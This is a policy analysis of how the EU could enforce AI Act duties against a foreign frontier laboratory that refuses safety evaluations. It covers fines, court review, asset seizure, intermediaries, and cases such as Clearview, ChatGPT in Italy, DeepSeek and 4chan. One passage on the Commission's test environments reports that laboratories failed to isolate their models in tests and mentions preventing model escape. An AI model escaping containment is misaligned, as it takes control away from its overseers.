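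Before fining a provider, the Commission opens proceedings and then sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to send a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has named in advance may see the full file, and they cannot share it with the provider. The laboratory's engineers, who understand the model best, might therefore be unable to read a competitor's evidence.

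The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, which court proceedings can extend.

These last steps do not require cooperation from outside the EU. If the laboratory never replies, the Commission can still complete the procedure and adopt a decision, but collecting any fine from an unwilling company is more difficult.

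### How large the fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to all four grounds for a fine, which are infringing the Act, failing to answer a request or answering it falsely, ignoring a measure, and refusing access for an evaluation.

Article 101 sets no lower cap for providers that withhold information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or 7.5 million euros. The mistake probably comes from Article 99(5), which, according to Mondaq, sets those figures for false information about AI systems. The laboratory in San Francisco therefore risks a fine of up to 600 million euros, not 200 million, if it refuses to open its model to evaluators.

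Christoph also gives the maximum fines under two other EU laws, which are 4% of worldwide annual turnover under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and 6% under the Digital Services Act. The GDPR has a fixed alternative of 20 million euros for its more serious breaches, while the Digital Services Act uses only the percentage.

| Worldwide turnover | AI Act, model providers | GDPR | Digital Services Act |
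|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €20 million | €6 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €800 million | €1.2 billion |
| €350 billion | €10.5 billion | €14 billion | €21 billion |

The fixed sum applies to companies with a turnover under 500 million euros. The smallest company in the table could in theory be fined 15% of its annual turnover, five times the share a large company risks. But the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice.

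For the largest company, roughly the size of Google's parent Alphabet, the cap is more than twice the 4.3 billion euros the Commission fined Google in 2018, then a record for a competition case. A first fine under the AI Act is unlikely to be nearly that large. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a large fine.

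The single cap on fines gives model providers less reason to withhold information, because they risk the same maximum fine for withholding it as for the breach itself. The Digital Services Act limits fines for withholding information to 1% of turnover, so a platform with a serious breach to hide might pay less by staying silent than by answering honestly.

The cap has two weaknesses against a frontier laboratory. It is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags when a company grows quickly. A laboratory that grew from 10 to 30 billion euros in a year would face a cap of 300 million, or 1% of its current turnover. Article 101 also doesn't specify whether turnover includes the provider's parent company. In competition cases the Commission usually counts the whole group, but a laboratory owned by a much larger company would have good reason to contest this.

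The Commission also cannot impose a daily penalty on a model provider that keeps refusing a request. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in passing, but it gives the Commission no power to impose them on model providers. For AI systems, the Omnibus allows such payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of 20 billion euros would owe up to 2.7 million euros a day, or 1 billion over a full year. With a model provider, the Commission could presumably send a new request and fine a second refusal, though the laboratory would argue that this punished it twice for the same conduct.

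### Review by the EU's judges

A foreign provider can challenge a fine before the EU's courts on the same terms as a European company. It has about two months to bring the case to the General Court, whose judgment can be appealed to the Court of Justice. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount set by the Commission. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so a laboratory ordered to withdraw its model would have to ask the court's president for a suspension.

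A case can easily outlast the model it concerns. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it two years later, not counting the time any appeal would take. A frontier laboratory usually replaces its best model several times in two years. A fine can still punish the company and clarify the law for its next model. But only interim measures or commitments are likely to change the model that worried the Dutch researchers while hospitals are still exposed to it.

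### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used its powers less than a month after they took effect, when it sent information requests to AI companies. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, so at least some must have gone out by then.

In one of two sets of requests, the Commission asked providers how they secure their models against theft and other threats, including threats from company insiders and from AI itself. It also asked about external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of this set, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

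The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. The Commission asked them to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. This fits its stated policy of talking first and using formal powers when talking is not enough. Some of these companies may be able to reply that their deadline has not passed, because providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

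Borak places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Chinese developers may well be among them, since none of the major ones had signed the Code and several offer models to Europeans, but neither account names a company. Little is known about the replies either. OpenAI and Anthropic answered their later requests about the break-ins in November. A Chinese developer's reply, or failure to reply, would be a better test of Article 91, because the company would have less to lose in Europe and might need its own government's permission to respond.

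### People and test environments

The Financial Express, citing the Associated Press, reports that the EU added 38 staff to the AI Office just before enforcement began. If nobody left and the spring count of more than 125 did not include them, the Office has somewhat more than 160 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Office's total also includes people who promote AI research and investment. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small.

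The Office's work has grown along with its staff. Besides supervising the AI systems that the Omnibus assigned to it, it will be responsible for checking some high-risk ones before they go on sale, though outside testing bodies will do the checks and the providers will pay for them. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on yearly negotiations. The Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules. Frontier models will probably be the most expensive things it has to test, but Articles 91 to 93 and 101 contain no similar provision for models.

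Outside experts can supply some of what the Office lacks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the scientific panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment, a German trade news site that cites Heise. It is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, but would not say which models it plans to test. If it tests them through an API, the models stay on the laboratories' servers, and the Commission mainly needs software tools and simulated targets, such as a copy of a hospital network. If it ever receives a model's weights, it will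 need powerful computers to run the model, strong security against theft, and enough isolation to prevent the model from escaping. OpenAI and Anthropic did not manage to isolate their models well enough in their own tests.

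## What the EU can do if a provider refuses

Suppose the laboratory in San Francisco refuses to let the AI Office's evaluators test whether its model can attack hospital software. The Commission fines it 600 million euros, the maximum for a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, and tells it to withdraw the model from the EU. The laboratory neither pays nor withdraws the model. The Commission now needs help from people and companies it can reach in Europe, such as bailiffs, app stores and the laboratory's customers.

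### Collecting a fine in Europe

Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes a Commission fine enforceable in every member state. To collect in Ireland, the Commission takes its decision to an authority designated by the Irish government. That authority checks only that the decision is genuine, then attaches an enforcement order. The Commission can then have the laboratory's property seized under Irish law. Irish courts can hear a complaint that the seizure was irregular but cannot reconsider the fine, and only the EU's courts can suspend enforcement. A fine from a national data protection authority is not automatically enforceable in other member states.

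The laboratory's income is usually worth a lot, though its bank accounts and office equipment may not be. If a French insurer owes the laboratory 2 million euros for using the model, a French bailiff can require the insurer to pay the Commission instead. The same method works on an app store's European company that collects subscriptions for the laboratory. If the laboratory earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, the fine would equal about six weeks of its European income. Collecting it would take longer, because the Commission would have to find each debtor, and customers who had paid in advance would owe nothing.

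The Commission rarely has to force a large company to pay a fine. A company that challenges a fine in court normally pays provisionally or provides a bank guarantee, so the money is available if it loses.

### The subsidiary and the representative

OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so a bailiff collecting the parent's debt cannot simply take money from the subsidiary's accounts. The bailiff can seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary and any licence fees the subsidiary owes the parent. In competition cases the Commission often avoids this problem by fining parent and subsidiary jointly, because competition law treats companies that act as one business as a single "undertaking". Article 101 of the AI Act refers to "providers" instead, and a subsidiary that only handles sales could argue that it isn't a provider.

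Seizing a subsidiary's property may also achieve little. In 2022 Russian authorities seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy, and Google kept its search engine and YouTube running from abroad.

Brazil had more success with X in 2024, but it used several methods at once. X had closed its Brazilian office in a dispute over court orders to block user accounts. A Supreme Court judge then froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls, and ordered network operators to block X. Within six weeks X had blocked the user accounts, named a representative and paid 28.6 million reais (about 5 million dollars) in fines. EU judges would probably not let the Commission take money from a sister company that had no part in the breach.

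An authorised representative is less useful than a subsidiary for collecting fines, because the AI Act imposes them on the provider. If the representative resigns because the laboratory is breaking the Act, the laboratory must appoint another or breach Article 54 as well. The Commission could also fine the laboratory for that breach, but the laboratory may not pay if it has already ignored an earlier fine.

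### Asking an American court

If the laboratory had too little property in Europe to cover the fine, the Commission could ask a Californian court to help collect it, but the request would almost certainly fail. In 1825 the US Supreme Court said that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and American judges still generally follow this rule. California's statute on foreign money judgments expressly excludes fines and penalties. Courts in most other countries, including China, are no more willing to collect a foreign regulator's fines.

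The Commission could not collect its fine in California, but a victim might be able to collect compensation there because the money goes to the victim. For example, a subscriber in Lyon who was harmed by taking two medicines together on a model's advice might win a judgment in France and collect it in California.

4chan, an American forum whose users post anonymously, has refused to pay fines under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires websites to keep children away from pornography and to assess the risk of illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the act, fined 4chan 20,000 pounds in October 2025 after it did not answer requests for information. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another 520,000 pounds, mostly for having no age checks, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered the March fine with a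 computer-generated picture of a giant hamster. Wilkins (2026), in *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan*, adds that Ofcom would charge a further 500 pounds a day for the missing age checks, for at most 60 days, if 4chan had not corrected the breach by 1 April.

In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had asked a federal court in Washington to declare the UK's Online Safety Act unenforceable against them (Inside Global Tech, *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability*, 2025). Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom has foreign sovereign immunity, the rule that generally protects a state's bodies from lawsuits in another state's courts (Curcio, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, 2026). He wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom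 rather than as a shield" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*).

In passages quoted by Byrne (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, the judge also observed that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, because the forums have no presence abroad. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and do not have to enforce penal ones. These remarks were not needed to decide the case, so they do not bind other judges. Byrne is also not a neutral source. But Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, made a similar point to a parliamentary committee in October, saying that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might have to accept that it could not recover the money.

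An AI laboratory could use only part of 4chan's defence. A forum can argue that a foreign speech rule violates the First Amendment, but a laboratory would find it harder to describe a demand for test results on hospital attacks as censorship. The rule against enforcing foreign penalties would still protect the laboratory, because it applies whatever the penalty was for.

Congress may weaken the regulators' position further. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, quotes Byrne on two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, that would remove the immunity of "foreign censors" and let Americans sue them in American courts. If one of these bills became law and covered the Commission's demands to a laboratory, the laboratory could sue the Commission without waiting for it to try to collect a fine.

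### Unpaid fines and changed websites

By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 online safety fines on 11 providers, totalling over 7 million pounds. Two providers had paid a combined 135,000 pounds, less than 2% of the total. The figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. He explains that where a company has no British assets, Ofcom may need foreign police and private investigators to find someone to pursue. Some services have incorporated in places where company registers record little about who owns a company.

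Few providers paid their fines, but the fines still had an effect on most of the websites. According to Dawes's evidence in LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*, two of the nine providers that had not paid had introduced effective age checks and four had blocked British visitors, which left three available and unchanged. In a later interview, she said nine of the 11 had either added protections or left Britain (LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*). Ofcom fined four more pornography providers a total of 875,000 pounds around the start of December, and Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* reports that all their sites had blocked British users.

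When a website's provider leaves a country, that can satisfy a regulator that wants to protect children there from the site. The AI Office would be less satisfied if the provider of a dangerous model left the EU, because criminals elsewhere could still use the model against a hospital in Lyon.

Ofcom's low collection rate is more relevant to a small AI developer with a popular model and no European office than to Google or OpenAI. Ofcom began mostly with small, risky services based abroad, and Griffiths expects larger companies to pay, since they usually have assets in Britain.

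### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the public internet and sells police and security agencies access to a searchable database of them. The database holds tens of billions of images, including many of Europeans who never agreed to be in it. The company says it has no office or customers in the EU.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI 20 million euros in 2022 for breaking data protection law. France added 5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million in 2024. The EU fines add up to nearly 96 million euros, and no authority has reported collecting any of it. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025,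 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A criminal case could matter to a manager who wants to travel to Europe, but the AI Act does not provide for prison sentences for providers of general-purpose models.

Britain fined Clearview 7.5 million pounds in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine the next year, finding that Clearview's work for foreign law enforcement and security agencies was outside the scope of the law. The Upper Tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025. According to the official summary of its ruling, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), "behavioural monitoring" can include automatically collecting and sorting images that someone might use later. The law also covers a foreign company whose data processing relates to monitoring by its clients, even if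 the company monitors nobody itself.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. That decision may have to wait, because Clearview obtained permission in December 2025 to challenge jurisdiction in the Court of Appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The appeal was still pending in March 2026 (Ashfords, *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*, 2026). Even if Clearview loses, Britain will have confirmed only its authority to make rules for the company, and will still have to find money it can seize.

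### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had more influence over OpenAI, though it never kept any of the company's money. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users and asked the authority to lift the ban. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante agreed to reconsider the ban because OpenAI had offered concrete measures to protect users and people whose data it had used for training.

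ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The company had published a clearer explanation of how it used personal data for training and given Europeans a form to object to this use. It also asked Italian users to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. These changes were modest, and OpenAI did not have to retrain the model, but the objection form also benefited users elsewhere in Europe.

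The Garante did not fine OpenAI until November 2024, when it ordered the company to pay 15 million euros and run a six-month public information campaign. It had found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis and had failed to report the March 2023 breach. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate", according to AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and challenged it in a Rome court. In March 2025 the court suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

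On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, ruled that the wrong authority had taken the decision and annulled it, so the fine and the guarantee lapsed. Under EU data protection law, a company with an establishment in one member state normally deals with that state's authority in cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment in February 2024, while the Italian case was under way. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before then. The judge disagreed, holding that a case must move to the new lead authority if there is no final decision yet.

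In an analysis cited by PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no European data protection fine against a generative AI company has survived.

Opening a European office gives a company property that bailiffs can seize, but under data protection law it also replaces many possible regulators with one. Four member states fined Clearview, which has no establishment in the EU. A laboratory could not use the argument OpenAI made in Rome under the AI Act, because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, wherever in Europe the provider has an office.

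### App stores, networks and cloud hosts

A regulator that cannot make a provider leave the market can try to order the companies that connect it to European users to cut it off. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Europe's network operators all have property in the EU and will usually obey an order there, but it is difficult to find a law that allows one.

The AI Act's measures for models are addressed to the provider. Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission order an app store to remove a model or a network operator to block it. Under EU rules on open internet access, operators can block a website if EU or national law requires it, but not just because an official asks them to.

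Product safety law may provide the missing power. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, authorities can require the removal of online content that offers a dangerous product. If nobody removes it, they can order internet companies to restrict access to the site, but only if the risk is serious and nothing else would work. The AI Office supervises chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model, so it could probably use this power against the San Francisco laboratory's chatbot. Its case would be weaker if the laboratory sold only access to the model, which European companies then built into their own software.

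Each intermediary can block only some access. If Apple removes an app, new users can't install it, but they can often open the same service in a browser. A network block stops only people who don't use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Cloud companies can do more to block business access. If Microsoft switched off the model at its data centre in Ireland, a bank using it there would lose that access, though the laboratory could still serve the bank directly from Texas.

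British law gives Ofcom clearer powers. It can ask a court for "business disruption measures", which can require advertisers to withdraw from a website or network operators to block it (Tubefilter, *4chan's feud with the U.K. previews the future of social media regulations*, 2026). Griffiths identifies several weaknesses. Ofcom must show that the breach is continuing, so it can't obtain an order against a site that has blocked British users but could readmit them at any time. An unpaid fine alone is not enough either. The law is also unclear about how an existing order can be extended to copies of the site at new addresses.

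The Commission would probably have the same difficulty with unpaid fines, because a laboratory that had fixed the model but refused to pay could fairly argue that a restriction was no longer necessary.

Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, accepts that Britain has "the sovereign right" to block 4chan on its own networks. He objects only to British demands that 4chan itself help. His position is consistent with the *Lotus* judgment.

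### DeepSeek in Italy, Germany and South Korea

In 2025, regulators in three countries took different measures against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose free chatbot had become popular worldwide that January. All three were concerned about how DeepSeek handled users' personal data, including transfers to China.

Italy acted fastest. The Garante asked DeepSeek's companies for information on 28 January, and they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority banned them from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before. The ban was an order to DeepSeek and did not oblige network operators to cut off the website, although people often call it a block.

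Germany acted against DeepSeek through the app stores. In May the Berlin data protection authority asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers lawful or remove its app from German stores. DeepSeek did neither, and in June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. A store that receives such a notice must examine it promptly and may become liable if it knowingly keeps illegal content available. But the notice is not an order, so Apple and Google, two American companies with no special expertise in Chinese data law, had to decide whether to remove the app.

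South Korea's privacy regulator negotiated with DeepSeek. It wrote to the company in January, and DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative and admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law. In mid-February DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads of its app, but existing users could keep using it and the website stayed open. The regulator then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had passed what users typed to a company in the ByteDance group. DeepSeek stopped sending that text to the ByteDance company in April, issued a new privacy policy, and reopened downloads at the end of the month.

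Korea got the clearest changes because DeepSeek wanted to return and knew what it had to do. Korea's suspension was also milder than the Italian ban. Italy's order protected new users sooner, but it could not make DeepSeek explain its data practices. The German notice relied least on DeepSeek's cooperation, but it also gave the regulator less control than the other two measures.

In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. DeepSeek had earlier told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it did not operate in Italy. But it offered the consumer authority binding commitments to improve the warnings, and the authority closed the case on that basis. It probably helped that better warnings are cheap, while changing where DeepSeek stores its data would have been expensive and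 might have required the Chinese government's cooperation.

### Customers, public buyers and other laws

Regulators can enforce rules more easily against European customers than against a foreign provider. Clearview has ignored its fines, but in 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about 250,000 euros) because officers had used Clearview unlawfully, and the police could not ignore that fine. The Dutch authority later warned that it might fine any Dutch organisation that used the service.

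Financial law contains the most developed version of this approach. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on computer failures in finance, supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical. Banks may keep using a designated supplier based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months. As a last resort, supervisors can tell banks to suspend their use of the service. The first list, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no standalone frontier laboratory. A listed laboratory that refused to deal with European supervisors could lose every bank in the EU as a customer, whether or not its fines were collected.

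Public bodies can also stop buying from the provider. EU procurement law lets them exclude a company for grave professional misconduct, normally for up to three years, and repeated refusal to obey the AI Act might qualify. Chinese companies have less protection than American ones because China has not joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement. Governments can also restrict their own staff's use of a provider's products without any finding against the provider, as the Czech government did when it barred DeepSeek from the state administration in July 2025.

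Other EU laws help only when the provider has broken them too. The Commission can impose daily penalties in competition cases, which it can't do to model providers under the AI Act. But refusing a safety test does not by itself restrict competition. The Digital Services Act could apply if a chatbot also worked as a search engine, and its strictest rules start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Data protection authorities can quickly ban the use of personal data, as Italy's did twice. But their orders have to concern personal data, so they don't fit the hospital's problem of a model that writes attack code.

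### Copies that nobody can recall

The German notice to Apple and Google concerned DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to DeepSeek's servers. In January 2025, DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download. No action against the app affected downloaded copies.

A closed service needs its provider for every answer, so if the San Francisco laboratory obeys a withdrawal order and stops responding to requests from Europe, the model becomes unavailable there. An open-weight model is a set of files. A company in Milan can copy them to its own server and run the model offline, and the developer receives no signal that it is doing so. If DeepSeek deleted the original files, the Milan copy would still work. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and pass on the files and has no clause for withdrawing permission.

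People also modify the copies. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to remove the Chinese censorship. DeepSeek itself released smaller models trained on R1's answers, the smallest of which can run on a laptop. A recall would have to cover thousands of versions under different names, and nobody has a list of the people who hold them. Safety fixes have the same problem, because the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone replace the old one.

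DeepSeek's main models of that period were probably below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. R1 was built on a model that used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of these two figures, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The extra training for R1 added comparatively little. For an open-weight model above the threshold, the safety duties would prevent much harm only if the Commission enforced them before the model was published.

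Some developers may try to escape the rules by careful drafting. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They expect companies to distance their models from the EU market or to exploit the Act's exemptions, including the one for open-source releases. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models. A licence like this may show that the developer did not supply the model to Europe, but it can't stop a European from downloading a copy that someone else has posted.

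European law can still make such a model harder to find and misuse. A regulator can notify a website that hosts the weights in Europe, and the website risks liability if it knows the files are illegal and leaves them up. This would stop casual downloads, though a determined user could find a copy on a foreign server or a file-sharing network. The regulator would need a legal ground for calling the files illegal, and an unanswered withdrawal order is a better one than a general worry about safety. Cloud companies can refuse to offer the model to customers, which matters for the largest models because few people own computers that can run them.

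Businesses that use the model have duties of their own. A company that builds it into a product for hiring staff will have to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from December 2027, even if the developer has disappeared. A company can also become the model's provider if the developer excluded the EU, as in the example of the Brazilian app, or if the company retrains the model extensively. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold for such retraining at a third of the computation used for the original training, which few companies will reach.

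These duties work on a hospital, a bank or a software company in Milan, which all have inspectors, insurers and a reputation to protect. They don't affect a criminal who runs the model on a rented server to attack that hospital. The police would have to pursue him under ordinary criminal law, and the hospital would have to rely on its own defences.

The table compares the routes for three kinds of provider that refuse to cooperate.

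| Route | Closed service with EU staff and revenue | Closed service without them | Open-weight developer with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing assets and income | Strong: customers' payments can cover a fine | Weak: bailiffs find little or nothing | Weak: bailiffs find little or nothing |
| Subsidiary or representative | Bailiffs can seize shares in the subsidiary and debts it owes the parent | A representative, if there is one, holds documents but no money for the fine | The same, and smaller open models need no representative |
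| Foreign court | Rarely needed, and likely to refuse | Likely to refuse | Likely to refuse |
| App stores and network operators | Can cut off most consumers, given a legal basis | The best route against a consumer service, though VPNs get around a block | Can stop the developer's own app, but not copies of the model |
| Cloud hosts | Can stop access through European data centres | Useful only if the service runs on or sells through them | Can remove downloads and hosted versions in Europe |
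| Business customers and public buyers | Strong: losing them costs the provider revenue | Limited: the provider has few to lose | The main route: duties fall on whoever uses the model |
| Data protection, platform and competition law | Strong if the provider has also broken these laws | Bans may change the service, but fines go unpaid | Can reach European hosts and users, but hardly the developer |
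| Effect of a withdrawal, if the provider obeys | Ends the service in Europe | Ends the service in Europe | Ends official downloads and leaves existing copies working |

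## Who would lose more: retaliation, withdrawal and the bargaining between them

A laboratory that refuses to cooperate is betting that the EU will hold back, or that its European business is worth less than the cost of obeying. The EU has to consider whether the company might leave, and whether the US government might retaliate against European exports that have nothing to do with AI. Two simple comparisons describe these decisions:

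- The laboratory stays in the EU if its expected profit there is greater than the cost of compliance plus expected fines.
- The EU enforces its rules if the expected gain in safety is greater than the expected cost of losing the service plus the expected cost of retaliation.

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 10% chance of a 300 million euro fine counts as 30 million.

### A worked example

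The San Francisco laboratory in the earlier example has a turnover of 20 billion euros, 5 billion of it from the EU. All the numbers are hypothetical. If the laboratory left, it would lose the European revenue but save the cost of serving those customers. Suppose the difference is 1 billion euros a year. (The cost of training doesn't matter here, because the laboratory would train the model for its other customers anyway.) Compliance costs 150 million a year, and even a careful company faces a 10% chance of a 300 million fine for a mistake, which adds an expected 30 million. The total of 180 million is less than the 1 billion the laboratory would lose by leaving, so it stays.

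The laboratory could also stay and refuse to comply. That saves the 150 million cost of compliance but risks the maximum fine of 600 million. If the laboratory sees a 50% chance that the EU will impose and collect that fine, refusing costs it 300 million on average, so it complies.

Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that criminals use the model for attacks that cost Europe 20 billion euros, and that enforcement would halve this chance. The expected safety gain is then 400 million euros a year. Enforcement also carries a 2% chance that the laboratory leaves, which would cost its European customers 3 billion even after they switched to the next best model, and a 5% chance of American tariffs that would cost Europe 4 billion. The expected losses from these two risks are 60 million and 200 million. Their total of 260 million is less than the safety gain, so the EU enforces.

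| Assumption | Value in the example | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's yearly profit in the EU | €1 billion | Below €180 million, it leaves |
| Chance of the maximum fine for refusing | 50% | Below 30%, it stays but refuses |
| Cost of the attacks | €20 billion | Below €13 billion, the EU does not enforce |
| Chance that the laboratory leaves | 2% | Above 6.7%, the EU does not enforce |
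| Chance of American retaliation | 5% | Above 8.5%, the EU does not enforce |

The laboratory would leave the market only if its profit fell by more than four-fifths. But the EU would stop enforcing if the chance of retaliation rose from 5% to only 9%. If the laboratory notices this, it will lower its estimate of the chance of a fine, and once that estimate falls below 30%, refusing to comply becomes its cheapest option. A credible tariff threat can therefore end compliance even if no one leaves the market or pays a tariff.

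The least certain number is the cost of the attacks. If it were 200 billion euros, the safety gain would be 4 billion, and the EU should enforce even if it thought retaliation almost certain. Two officials who agree about trade may therefore disagree about enforcement if one takes catastrophic risks more seriously.

The example treats the EU as one person with one budget, but a carmaker in Bavaria would pay for a trade dispute while the hospital in Lyon would get most of the benefit. The example also leaves out other laboratories, which would learn from the case how seriously to take the rules.

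### What companies have withheld from Europe

Technology companies have threatened to leave Europe more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Meta told investors in 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it could not send data to the United States. In 2023 it was fined 1.2 billion euros for those transfers, but it did not withdraw.

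Delays are much more common.

| Product | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Main issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish data protection authority |
| Meta's Threads | July 2023 | December 2023 | Platform rules on combining users' data |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | No specific reason given |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, text only | Training on Europeans' posts |
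| Meta's Llama 3.2 multimodal models | September 2024 | Not licensed to people and companies based in the EU | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific reason given |

Most of these products arrived within a year. EU law did not cause all of the delay, since companies also need time to add languages and servers, and Bard reached Canada even later than Europe. All the releases in the table came before the AI Act's duties for models began in August 2025, so they provide little evidence of how laboratories will respond to those duties.

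Meta's multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, are the clearest case of a frontier developer withholding a model. In July 2024 the company said it would not release them in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its main concern was whether data protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' public posts. It kept the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025, a month before the Irish data protection authority let this training go ahead. European developers therefore had no licence to build on either the multimodal Llama 3.2 models or Llama 4. But the Llama 3.2 licence let Europeans use finished products that contained the models, and in the spring of 2025 Meta began letting people in EU countries ask its smart glasses questions about images. Meta thus withheld the models themselves, which earned it little directly, while supplying a product it could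 sell.

Permanent withdrawals follow the same pattern. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in the autumn of 2025, when a new law required them to label such adverts and disclose who had paid for them. In Canada, Meta blocked news links in August 2023 rather than pay publishers for them. In each case, the company gave up something troublesome and not very profitable and kept the rest of its business there.

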